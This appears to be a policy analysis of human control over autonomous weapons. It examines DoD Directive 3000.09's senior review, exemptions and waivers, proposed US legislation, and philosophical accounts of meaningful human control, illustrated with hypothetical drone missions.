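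According to Just Security, searching for the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original targets could be held responsible if the drones then violated the law of war. The article asks the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. Under one workable rule, a group would remain selected only while people or sensors tracked its members continuously. After a gap, an operator would have to select the targets again. This would make some attacks fail, but it would also give the operator a clear moment to refuse.

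### When the weapon must stop or ask

The directive requires weapons that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or obtain more input from an operator. This is the closest the directive comes to creating a checkpoint during a mission.

The 2012 version mentioned only a timeframe, and allowed a weapon to "seek" more input from a human operator. The 2023 version added the geographic area and other constraints, and replaced "seek" with "obtain", which is stronger because a weapon can seek input without getting it. Under the current wording, the weapon must end the engagement if the operator does not reply or if jamming blocks the reply. With a human on the loop, the weapon would continue in both cases, because it stops only if the operator intervenes.

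Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a radar vehicle by noon, and only within a particular valley. At 11:58 the drone is still chasing the vehicle, which is about to cross the ridge. The drone has to check the time and its position against these limits and calculate that it cannot finish within them. It then breaks off or contacts the operator, who can extend the limits or refuse.

The machine itself has to detect that the condition applies. If an enemy feeds the drone false satellite navigation signals, it may calculate that it is still in the valley when it is already over the next town. Nobody would receive a request, and the operator might take the silence to mean that all was well. The directive requires realistic testing against enemies who take countermeasures, but the goal is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will stay within its limits, not a guarantee.

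More basically, the clause applies only when a weapon has trouble finishing an engagement. A drone that quickly destroys one vehicle after another within its limits never has to get further input from its operator. The directive does not define an engagement either, so it is unclear whether each new vehicle begins a new one. Even if it does, the clause does not require new input between engagements. An operator who watched the first strike and wanted no part in the second would need another way to stop it.

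The clause also would not necessarily help with the scattered tanks. They could all still be inside the permitted area with an hour left, so the swarm would be within its time and area limits. But the directive refers to "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and a commander could use these to make dispersal a reason to stop. For example, the commander could allow the drones to attack only while at least eight of the ten tanks were within 500 meters of one another. If the tanks spread out farther, the drones would have to end the engagement or get new input. The directive allows a commander to set such a constraint but does not require it.

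### Who could refuse, and when

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not specify a stage at which someone could refuse to use force. The definitions come closer because they require an operator to activate an autonomous weapon and to select the target or specific target group for a semi-autonomous one. An operator could refuse a whole mission at activation, or a particular target or group at selection.

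Neither act belongs to an identified role that a commander cannot bypass. Anyone who operates the weapon counts as an operator, so if a crew refused, their commander could replace them or operate the weapon personally. The directive requires protection against tampering and interference by unauthorized parties, but that would not stop a commander with valid access.

The directive does more to ensure that operators understand their weapon than that they understand their target. To help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets, it requires controls that are easy for trained operators to understand, show which actions the system will perform, and give feedback on its status. An operator with such controls could still lack important information about the target, such as whether a building is now being used as a school.

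Outsiders also have no guaranteed way to check what happened. The technology and data sources must be auditable by "relevant personnel", who could all be inside the Pentagon. The requirement does not mention a record of who approved a particular strike.

Congress has considered making the standard more specific. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which would extend the duty from designing weapons to using them. The draft would also require weapons to be designed and used so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

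The Senate draft includes substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise or stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. But the definition includes the ability to supervise or stop the weapon only "when appropriate given system design". "Appropriate" would still be undefined, and the exception could defeat the purpose of the rule. If engineers built a drone without a communications link, that design could exempt it from the requirement that someone be able to stop it.

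The bill would be more useful to someone investigating a strike, because it would require records of the target data, the weapon's decision logic and the operator's actions in enough detail for a later review. It would also let operators report concerns "without fear of reprisal", but only about whether the weapon is reliable or its interface adequate. That provision would not protect an operator who trusted the weapon but objected to the order.

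## The approvals that the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives its clearest power of refusal to a few senior Pentagon officials, who exercise it before a weapon reaches its users. Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon must go through a procedure called the senior review, in which three officials must approve it before formal development and three must also approve it before fielding.

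### Three approvals, twice

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, take part in both reviews. The third official is different in each.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third approver | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
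| Human judgment | The design would allow appropriate levels of it | Equipment, procedures and training demonstrably allow it |
| Limits on engagements | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or get operator input | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures and their consequences | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
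| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

For weapons that use AI, the officials must also check at both approval stages for consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI.

Formal development starts fairly late, at "Milestone B" in the largest programs and after a preliminary design review in others. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). That category includes lab work, early prototypes and field experiments, so engineers can build an autonomous drone and fly it on a test range before any of the three officials has to approve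 it.

Fielding includes any operational use of a weapon, however the Pentagon acquired it, but not testing, exercises or experiments. A unit that takes ten prototype drones to a war zone for use in combat has fielded them, even if the Pentagon never orders more.

All three officials must approve a weapon, so any one of them can block it. Leaving the request unanswered also blocks it, because under the directive's flow chart, the military must not develop or field a system unless the review results in approval. Senior review resembles the coded lock on a nuclear weapon in this respect, but the lock physically prevents arming. A drone waiting in a warehouse for approval works as well as an approved one, and only the rules keep it there.

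The legal reviews must cover domestic law as well as the law of war, so a lawyer could object to a weapon that a military service intended to use unlawfully inside the United States. But lawyers review the use that the service declares, and a service is unlikely to declare an unlawful one.

### What escapes senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon, which still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process:

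- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming

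The last three exemptions apply only to weapons used against materiel, which means equipment and not people.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023 and may be the widest. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word ‘defending’ is doing a ton of work". A drone over enemy territory is nearly always in some danger, so almost any weapon on it could count as defensive. His example was a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, and tanks, though materiel, usually have people inside.

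The 2023 text also extended the exemption for base defense to networked weapons away from the base. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may still fire if the network fails and its distant supervisor can neither see what is happening nor give orders. The directive's glossary casts some doubt on this, because it requires an operator-supervised weapon to be designed so that operators can end an engagement even during a system failure, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a weapon that nobody can stop once the link is down does not qualify as operator-supervised and therefore needs senior review. The directive does not state which reading is correct.

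A new weapon can also rely on an earlier approval if it is not substantially different from the approved one. Officials have to compare the two weapons' algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and likely countermeasures. The directive does not specify how large a difference counts as substantial, which is awkward for software that engineers update every few weeks. Each update might be too small to need a new review, but after fifty of them a drone could choose its targets quite differently.

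The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, and Human Rights Watch lists the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks that go with them, but the separate duties to test weapons and review their legality remain.

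Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, under a provision of the defense law for fiscal year 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*). The weapon could therefore be in combat for four weeks before the committees are notified. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last.

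The military service that wants a weapon seems to be the first to judge whether it is exempt from review. The services submit weapons for review, and if a service asks, a Pentagon working group advises on whether a particular weapon needs review. The directive calls for a written record of each exemption decision, once before formal development and again before fielding, so an inspector could later find out who made it.

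### What is known about the reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The publication suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and dangerous enough to need a review, or the Pentagon had waived the requirement for any weapon that did.

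The absence of reviews also has more innocent explanations. Paul Scharre told the same outlet that the 2012 directive did not explain how to start a review or whom to ask. Many of the most autonomous systems were still experiments, which need no approval. The requirement may also have influenced designs without anyone ever holding a review, since a service could avoid one by leaving target selection to an operator.

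Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss whether any particular weapon had gone through the review process. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified. This suggests some weapons had entered review by then, though the expert may only have meant that the new procedures were in operation.

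The Pentagon was still saying little in December 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Congress then required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, with the first due by the end of 2025. The reports go to the defense committees and may include a classified annex, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing such weapons. The public still does not know how many weapons have passed, failed or bypassed senior review.

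It is also hard to judge how thorough any reviews have been. The approvers depend on other offices for evidence, and some of these are short of people or money. As of February 2026, the office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), a report on a government audit. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut for the office that oversees operational testing.

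### Applying the five-part test

Senior review does better on the test than anything else in the directive, but only for the decision about whether a weapon enters service. The directive fixes both stages of review in advance, identifies the approvers by role, and allows no weapon to proceed without their approval. Unlike an operator with 20 seconds to decide, the approvers face no countdown, and they can ask for test results and legal advice.

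The third condition also requires that nobody can bypass these officials, but the Deputy Secretary can do so with a waiver. The directive is also an internal policy that a Deputy Secretary approved and the Pentagon can rewrite.

All the approvers serve under the same Secretary of Defense, so three signatures may offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose each official has a 30% chance of refusing a dubious weapon. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

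1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

If all three instead follow the Secretary's known wishes, they will always agree with one another, and the chance falls back to 30%. A Secretary determined to have the weapon could lower it further by choosing or pressing for compliant officials.

Outsiders can check the process only in part. Every member of the working group must be a federal employee or on active duty. The defense committees provide outside scrutiny because they receive reports on approvals and notices of waivers, but they receive these only after officials have decided.

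The larger limitation is that officials approve a weapon, not each strike. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a program called Replicator to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Its leaders said that these were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, but a single approval could cover purchases on that scale. If three officials approved an autonomous drone and the military bought 3,000 of them, nobody would have to ask those officials about any of the missions that followed.

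The directive tries to keep later use close to what the officials approved. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its missions, environment or targets differ substantially. Suppose officials approved a drone for attacking armored vehicles in open country, and a commander later wanted to send it against a crowd in an American city. All three would differ, but the rule refers to modified versions, so the commander might argue that an unmodified drone needs no new review, and the drone would still work even if that argument were wrong.

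### The update due in September 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered that the directive be updated by September 3 and reviewed every year. As of December 5, no update had been publicly reported, so it is not known whether the approvers, the exemptions or the waiver will change.

The memorandum does not mention senior review or human judgment over the use of force. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could justify faster or fewer reviews, but it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that people can monitor and correct. It orders a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the new policy on military AI may never become public.

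A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that weapons will malfunction, since soldiers have to stand near them, but it does not address the fear that the wrong people will control a reliable weapon.

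Yearly reviews could keep the policy up to date, but they would also give each administration frequent chances to loosen it, which might take only a small change to a definition. If "specific target group" came to include every tank in a valley, drones that now need senior review could be classed as semi-autonomous and no longer need it, without any change to the approval rules.

Congress should learn of any new version of the directive, even one that is not made public. A law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

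### Autonomous Warfare Command

Nothing published so far gives the new Autonomous Warfare Command a role in approving weapons. Vincent describes a November 30 memo from the leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command. They planned to talk to Congress by December 31 about "service-like authorities" and powers to acquire weapons, and to send President Trump their choice of commander by January 7, 2027. They wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the Secretary can delegate whatever authority is already available.

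The directive gives US Special Operations Command the same duties as the military services, so the command develops and tests its own weapons and submits them for senior review. If Autonomous Warfare Command's service-like authorities followed this model, it would apply for approvals rather than grant them. But it would have an early say in whether its weapons needed senior review, while its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned forces.

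Congress has been considering a similar command. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defense bill would give the command responsibilities including training, doctrine and operations through other commands. The listed responsibilities do not include approving weapons.

### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

The review would be harder to weaken if it were in a statute, because the Pentagon cannot rewrite statutes. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would write the existing review process into law, along with its standards for human judgment and responsibility. The committee approved it 18 to 9 in June, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. The House committee had approved its own, less specific version 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk. In mid-July, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) still compared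 two separate bills. The legislation's later status is unconfirmed.

The Senate text would also prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). NOTUS found that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

Much of the committee's text follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill does divide "appropriate levels of human judgment" into Level 1, for weapons that would pose little or no risk to human life if they failed, and Level 2, for those that would pose a moderate or high risk. The levels do not specify what a person must do before a Level 2 weapon fires.

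The Coons–Reed bill would strengthen the approvals in some ways and weaken them in others. Review would begin earlier, before prototyping, and would extend to AI systems that are not weapons. Each approval would expire after three years, giving officials a new chance to refuse a weapon already in service. But a single official, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, would verify weapons at both stages, and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman before fielding. In the earlier example, the chance of a refusal would be 30% even if that official were fully independent. The committee's version may keep all three approvers, since the Arms Control Association describes it as codifying the current process.

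The Coons–Reed bill would extend the power of refusal beyond the Pentagon to Congress's defense committees. It requires continuous human oversight but allows an exception for a weapon that the Secretary finds safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would have to notify the committees, and any one of them could veto the exception by objecting within 30 days. If none objected, the exception would take effect without their approval. A court might strike down this veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, and a single committee would have an even weaker claim.

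The same bill addresses misuse at home more directly than the directive does. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomy or AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant based on probable cause. But it exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", and the officials who wanted to use the weapon would probably be the first to decide whether their plan qualified.

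## Whether human control needs a moment of decision

Senior review gives a few officials a set moment to refuse a new weapon, but neither "meaningful human control" nor "appropriate levels of human judgment" clearly specifies such a moment for each strike. Scholars disagree about whether that is a defect. Some think a person must decide at or near the time of an attack. Others think control comes from the work of many people, or from how a system is built, and does not depend on any single moment.

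### The argument for a fixed point

The argument has three premises:

1. A person can withhold authorization only if someone or something asks for it.
2. Asking happens at a particular time.
3. If a standard does not fix that time, whoever runs the operation chooses it.

It concludes that a standard that fixes no time cannot guarantee anyone a chance to refuse.

The first premise is true if "asking" is read broadly, to include any case where an attack can't proceed until a person acts. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) retells a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands, and did not shoot. Nobody had asked for Orwell's permission, but the rifle would not fire until he pulled the trigger, so he still had to decide whether to shoot. People can also obstruct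 an attack that would proceed without them, for example by cutting a cable, but that is more like a veto than like withholding authorization.

The second premise allows for a long period as well as an instant. Some trains brake automatically unless the driver keeps a pedal pressed. A weapon could similarly fire only while an operator held down a switch. A military could also ask several people for approval at different stages. The argument therefore supports having at least one fixed point, which need not be the final moment.

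The third premise is more doubtful, because if the standard does not fix the time, doctrine or the weapon's design may. But the people who run operations often write the doctrine too, and a weapon's designers may work for another country. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, explains that Australia has not published a choice between its allies' standards. Australian commanders in a coalition therefore work to whichever standard the partner built into the targeting software. The premise should refer to whoever runs the operation or builds its tools.

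A person who can choose when to consent to the use of force can do so very early. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) mentions aircraft whose crews flick a "consent" switch at the start of a mission, which lets the electronics release flares and other countermeasures without further approval. This is sensible for flares, but if an armed drone had the same switch, its operator would have consented to every missile before takeoff.

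The conclusion is slightly too strong. A standard could require someone's consent to every strike without fixing when, and that person would always have a chance to refuse. However, a commander who wanted no refusals could ask in January for consent to all the strikes in June. Without a fixed time, a standard can guarantee that someone is asked, but not that they know what they would be refusing. It would be enough to fix the time as "after the weapon has found its target and before it fires".

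### The freedom not to shoot

The argument shows what a guarantee requires, but not why anyone should want one. Shany and Shereshevsky offer a reason that applies even if autonomous weapons follow the law of war better than soldiers do. The law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never requires them to. Orwell could lawfully have fired but did not, whereas a weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would never make that exception. An army of such weapons might always use all the force the law allows.

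Shany and Shereshevsky build on the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who argues that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise". In their view, a soldier who holds fire, whether out of compassion or on a whim, shows that the outcome was still open, and they consider this openness part of human dignity.

One objection is that soldiers who are free to spare people are also free to kill them out of anger. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that if a weapon greatly reduced suffering, that benefit might outweigh their argument. They also concede that engineers might one day build weapons that sometimes hold fire, though they see few signs that states plan to.

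Their argument supports a weaker requirement than a checkpoint. They count a human on the loop as having meaningful control, although the weapon fires unless that person intervenes. They also require only a formal ability to choose, which an officer keeps even when deferring to targeting software under pressure.

The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro go further and insist that a person make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda (2015) disagrees in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluding that in many situations weapons could lawfully perform targeting tasks without direct human input. The state would have to follow steps like NATO's, and people would still have to decide when and how to use the weapons.

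### A bomb dropped through cloud

Ekelhof challenges the idea of a single decisive moment, even for weapons that a person releases. The research draws on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog article, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

Before the pilot takes off, intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander approve the compound as a target, and others estimate the harm to civilians and recommend a weapon. The pilot receives the coordinates and flies until the target is in range. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite navigation. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyze whether the attack is lawful.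 If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not need to ask for approval in flight.

If control depends on the moment of release, it rests with someone who knows very little about the target. Ekelhof compares looking only at the use of the weapon to doing a jigsaw puzzle while staring at one corner through a straw, and suggests asking instead how the military as a whole controls its critical decisions. In NATO's process, staff select targets before anyone chooses a weapon, and intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work.

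This is a serious objection to placing all human control at the point of release. In Minab, for example, the planners relied on old data about the school, and a pilot who could refuse to release the weapon would probably not have saved it.

The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* argues that agency emerges from the interaction between people and AI, so neither can be understood in isolation. If so, a record that an officer approved a strike would not show how much of the decision was the officer's.

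But Ekelhof's evidence shows that many people contribute to a strike, not that each of them must consent to it. At the board that reviews NATO targets, legal advisers and intelligence staff inform the commander, who approves, disapproves or suspends each target. A lawyer who objects to a target cannot stop the strike unless the commander agrees. In the F-16 example, the attack needs both the commander's approval and the pilot's press of the switch, so each of them has a chance to refuse. If an autonomous drone replaced the pilot, that second chance to refuse would disappear, even if everyone else did the same work.

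### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, approach the problem through the philosophy of moral responsibility. They start from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They adapt this theory to machines by proposing two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

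- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter to them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a captain sends an armed drone to patrol an evacuated stretch of coast for three days and destroy rocket launchers. The captain wants to stop the rockets without killing civilians. The drone satisfies the tracking condition if it would attack a launcher standing alone, hold fire if children were beside it, and not attack a crane that looks like a launcher.

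The drone must respond correctly even if the facts are different, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this requirement from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They illustrate it with software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, and so would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone that recognized launchers by the wet sand under them could mistake another object on wet sand for a launcher.

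Tracing is satisfied if the captain knows that the drone misjudges shapes in fog and accepts responsibility for using it. It fails if nobody does both, for example when the programmers know about this flaw but leave the decision to the captain, who accepts responsibility but believes the drone sees perfectly.

Suppose the captain launches the drone on Monday. At 3 a.m. on Wednesday, while the captain is asleep, the drone finds a launcher, detects no civilians and destroys the launcher. The drone meets both conditions, although nobody approved that strike. The person who satisfies tracing could be a designer, so the conditions do not require a human to launch the drone.

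Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control something without being close to it in time or space, and they credit Roorda with recognizing this. But they do not think existing military procedures are enough. In 2018 they argued that the robots of the time would probably fail the tracking condition in complex environments, so their theory did not justify letting those robots attack unsupervised.

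Tracking might require the captain to have some way of stopping the drone. If the two sides agreed to a ceasefire, the captain's reasons would change, and the drone would have to respond to that change. But this would be a veto, so the drone would still fire if the captain slept through the news.

The conditions offer even less protection against a commander who means harm. Tracking does not specify whose reasons the system must follow, so they could be a commander's, a designer's or a legislator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. They argue that both conditions are satisfied, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander is clearly to blame. Both conditions would still be satisfied if a sergeant objected while loading the weapon.

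### Turning the conditions into tests

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to turn tracking into design requirements for engineers, using the example of cars that can switch between human and automated driving. They order a driver's reasons from proximal to distal. A car might turn right because the driver wants to leave the highway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. For the drone, the reasons might range from hitting one launcher to protecting a town to winning the war.

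This scale ranks reasons but does not score them. Veluwenkamp (2022) notes that its inventors do not define it exactly, saying only that proximal reasons are often simpler and closer in time to the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that engineers may need a threshold for how reliably a system responds to relevant facts, which is easier to measure.

Suppose testers show the drone 1,000 simulated launchers, half of them with civilians nearby. It holds fire in 490 of the 500 scenes with civilians and attacks in 480 of the 500 without. Those scores are high, but if every simulated launcher stands on wet sand, they are weak evidence of how the drone would perform on other terrain.

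The scores also do not measure whether anyone could refuse. To find out, testers could repeat all 1,000 scenes with an operator who never touches the controls. A weapon that waits for authorization would never fire, while the captain's drone would fire 490 times, as it did before (480 correct attacks and 10 mistakes).

Veluwenkamp's main objection is that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts for or against the action. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative reason to. A captain may want to attack a bus because he believes it carries soldiers when it carries children. A drone that tracked the captain's motivating reasons would attack the bus, while one that tracked normative reasons would spare it.

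Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. On theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, people with irresistible addictions act on their own desires but do not control their actions, because they cannot respond to good reasons to stop. If this is right, a weapon that obediently carried out a massacre would fail the tracking condition, contrary to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imply about the unlawful attack. Tracking would then be a better safeguard against misuse, but it would rely on the weapon to hold fire, and a commander who could change the weapon's software could remove the safeguard.

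Veluwenkamp also points out that some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, hold that everyone has the same normative reasons. If so, we cannot tell by tracking those reasons whether the captain or the programmer is responsible for a strike. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is to determine responsibility by tracing alone. Tracing requires someone who understands the system, but it still doesn't require anyone to approve the strike.

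### Many people or one

Spreading control over many people gives more of them a chance to notice a mistake, but each may assume that someone else has checked. Suppose one careful officer would catch 80% of mistaken targets. If six people share the job and each relies on the others so much that they catch only 20%, the chance that at least one catches a given mistake is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%.

The six do slightly worse than the one careful officer. If each caught 30%, together they would catch about 88% and do better. This assumes their mistakes are independent. If all six rely on the same outdated photograph, adding more people may not help.

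A single decision point is easier for outsiders to verify, because they only need to know whether one person approved the strike. But a commander who wants an unlawful strike then has to replace or intimidate only that person. When a strike depends on many people, more of them can refuse, but only if they know what they are helping with. According to Ekelhof, analyzing an enemy's systems for possible targets can take many months and should preferably begin in peacetime. An analyst who would have refused to help with a particular strike may therefore have finished the necessary work before anyone planned the strike.

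A military can combine the two approaches by putting several fixed decision points into a process that many people share. The article on The Cove proposes requiring a second person to authorize any AI-recommended strike that exceeds some threshold, such as a certain risk to civilians. Each unit would specify that person's rank and role, the longest delay allowed and how to record the authorization. The proposal doesn't specify what happens if the second person doesn't answer in time. If the strike would go ahead anyway, that person could only veto it, and their authorization would not be required.

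### Good control and a guaranteed refusal

Ekelhof and the philosophers are right that good control depends heavily on planning, information and design, most of which come before the last moment. Supporters of a fixed point are right that none of this guarantees anyone a chance to stop a particular strike. A weapon can have either property without the other:

| | The strike waits for a person | The strike does not wait |
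|---|---|---|
| **Good control** | An operator studies live video of a launcher and fires | The captain's drone correctly destroys a launcher while the captain sleeps |
| **Poor control** | Someone presses a button whenever a light comes on | A drone attacks a crane because the captain misunderstood what it could recognize |

The drone that works while the captain sleeps may kill fewer civilians than the person pressing the button, provided the captain means well. But if the captain orders an attack on a protest, the drone is more dangerous because it responds to the captain's reasons, while the person at the button could still refuse.

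## One drone mission judged by each standard

This section uses an invented case. A commander sends forty armed drones to patrol 400 square kilometers of enemy-held countryside for 72 hours, with orders to attack armed vehicles. The drones take turns flying and recharging. They find 30 targets, five of them while jamming has cut the radio link. The drones are assumed to recognize every vehicle correctly and to attack every target they find unless a person or a rule prevents it.

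| Standard | Chances to refuse | The five targets found without a link | Attacks if nobody acts after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Activation and 25 decisions | Drones hold fire until the link returns | 0 |
| Human on the loop | Activation and 25 vetoes | Drones attack and nobody can stop them | 30 |
| Human out of the loop | Activation | Drones attack | 30 |
| Meaningful human control, if each vehicle is a separate attack | 30 decisions | Drones hold fire until the link returns | 0 |
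| Meaningful human control, if the whole patrol is one attack | One decision | Drones attack | 30 |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Activation, plus operator input if an engagement would exceed its time or area limits | Drones attack within those limits | Up to 30 |

Some of these entries depend on design details. With a human in the loop, the operator could make up to five more decisions if the vehicles were still there when the link returned. The row for a human on the loop applies if engineers built the drones to continue without a signal. The last row applies if US officials approved the drones as autonomous weapons, since "armed vehicles" is a type of target rather than a specific target group.

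The operator in this mission would usually have time to decide on each target, although a common argument against requiring this is that people are too slow. The 30 targets in 72 hours average one every 2.4 hours. At ten minutes each, the 25 decisions would take just over four hours in total. The operator would be rushed only if the drones found many vehicles at once, such as a convoy of twelve.

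The main loss comes from the jamming. If three of the five vehicles drive away before the link returns, the patrol loses a tenth of its targets. An enemy that could jam the link for all three days would prevent every attack.

For meaningful human control, the choice between 30 decisions and one depends on the unit of attack. The earlier model of civilian traffic suggests that treating the patrol as one attack would stretch the standard very far. If civilian vehicles turn up at a rate of 0.1 per square kilometer per hour, the expected number that arrive after the commander's last look is

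0.1 × 400 × 72 = 2,880.

Article 36 would probably conclude that nobody can judge such an attack in advance, but a government that reads the UN text as Turkey does could still accept the attack.

### Adding an expiry, a boundary or a renewal

A military could add chances to refuse, without requiring a decision for every target, by making the attacks stop unless someone reauthorizes them. One way is to have the authorization expire after, say, 24 hours. The drones would then return to base, and someone would have to activate them again. Another is compulsory renewal, under which the drones stay in the air but hold fire at fixed intervals until a person authorizes them to continue.

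If the interval divides evenly into the 72 hours, the number of authorizations, including the first, is 72 divided by the interval.

| Interval | Authorizations | Average targets per authorization |
|---|---|---|
| No renewal | 1 | 30 |
| 24 hours | 3 | 10 |
| 12 hours | 6 | 5 |
| 6 hours | 12 | 2.5 |

If the mission must be renewed every 12 hours, an operator who changes their mind just after renewing it may have to watch about five more attacks before the next chance to refuse. This is a much weaker check than a decision for each target, but much stronger than a single decision on Monday that covers everything until Thursday.

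Renewal also limits how many targets the drones attack during jamming. Suppose the link fails at hour 30 and returns at hour 42. The renewal due at hour 36 can't get through, so the drones hold fire for the last six hours. At one target every 2.4 hours, they would attack two or three of the five vehicles and spare the rest. A shorter renewal interval would spare more vehicles but give the enemy more to gain from jamming.

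The operator renewing the mission doesn't know what the drones will find next, but can learn what they have done so far. If each renewal request came with images of the last five attacks, an operator who saw a burned-out ambulance would have a reason to refuse. Without the images, operators could start approving requests out of habit.

A fixed boundary adds a chance to refuse only when somebody wants to move it. The military could create more chances by dividing the 400 square kilometers into four sectors and requiring a separate authorization for each. If the drones spent 18 hours in each sector, the expected unseen traffic per authorization would be 0.1 × 100 × 18 = 180 vehicles, a sixteenth of the original figure. However, a boundary depends on navigation, which an enemy can falsify, while a timer needs only a clock inside the drone.

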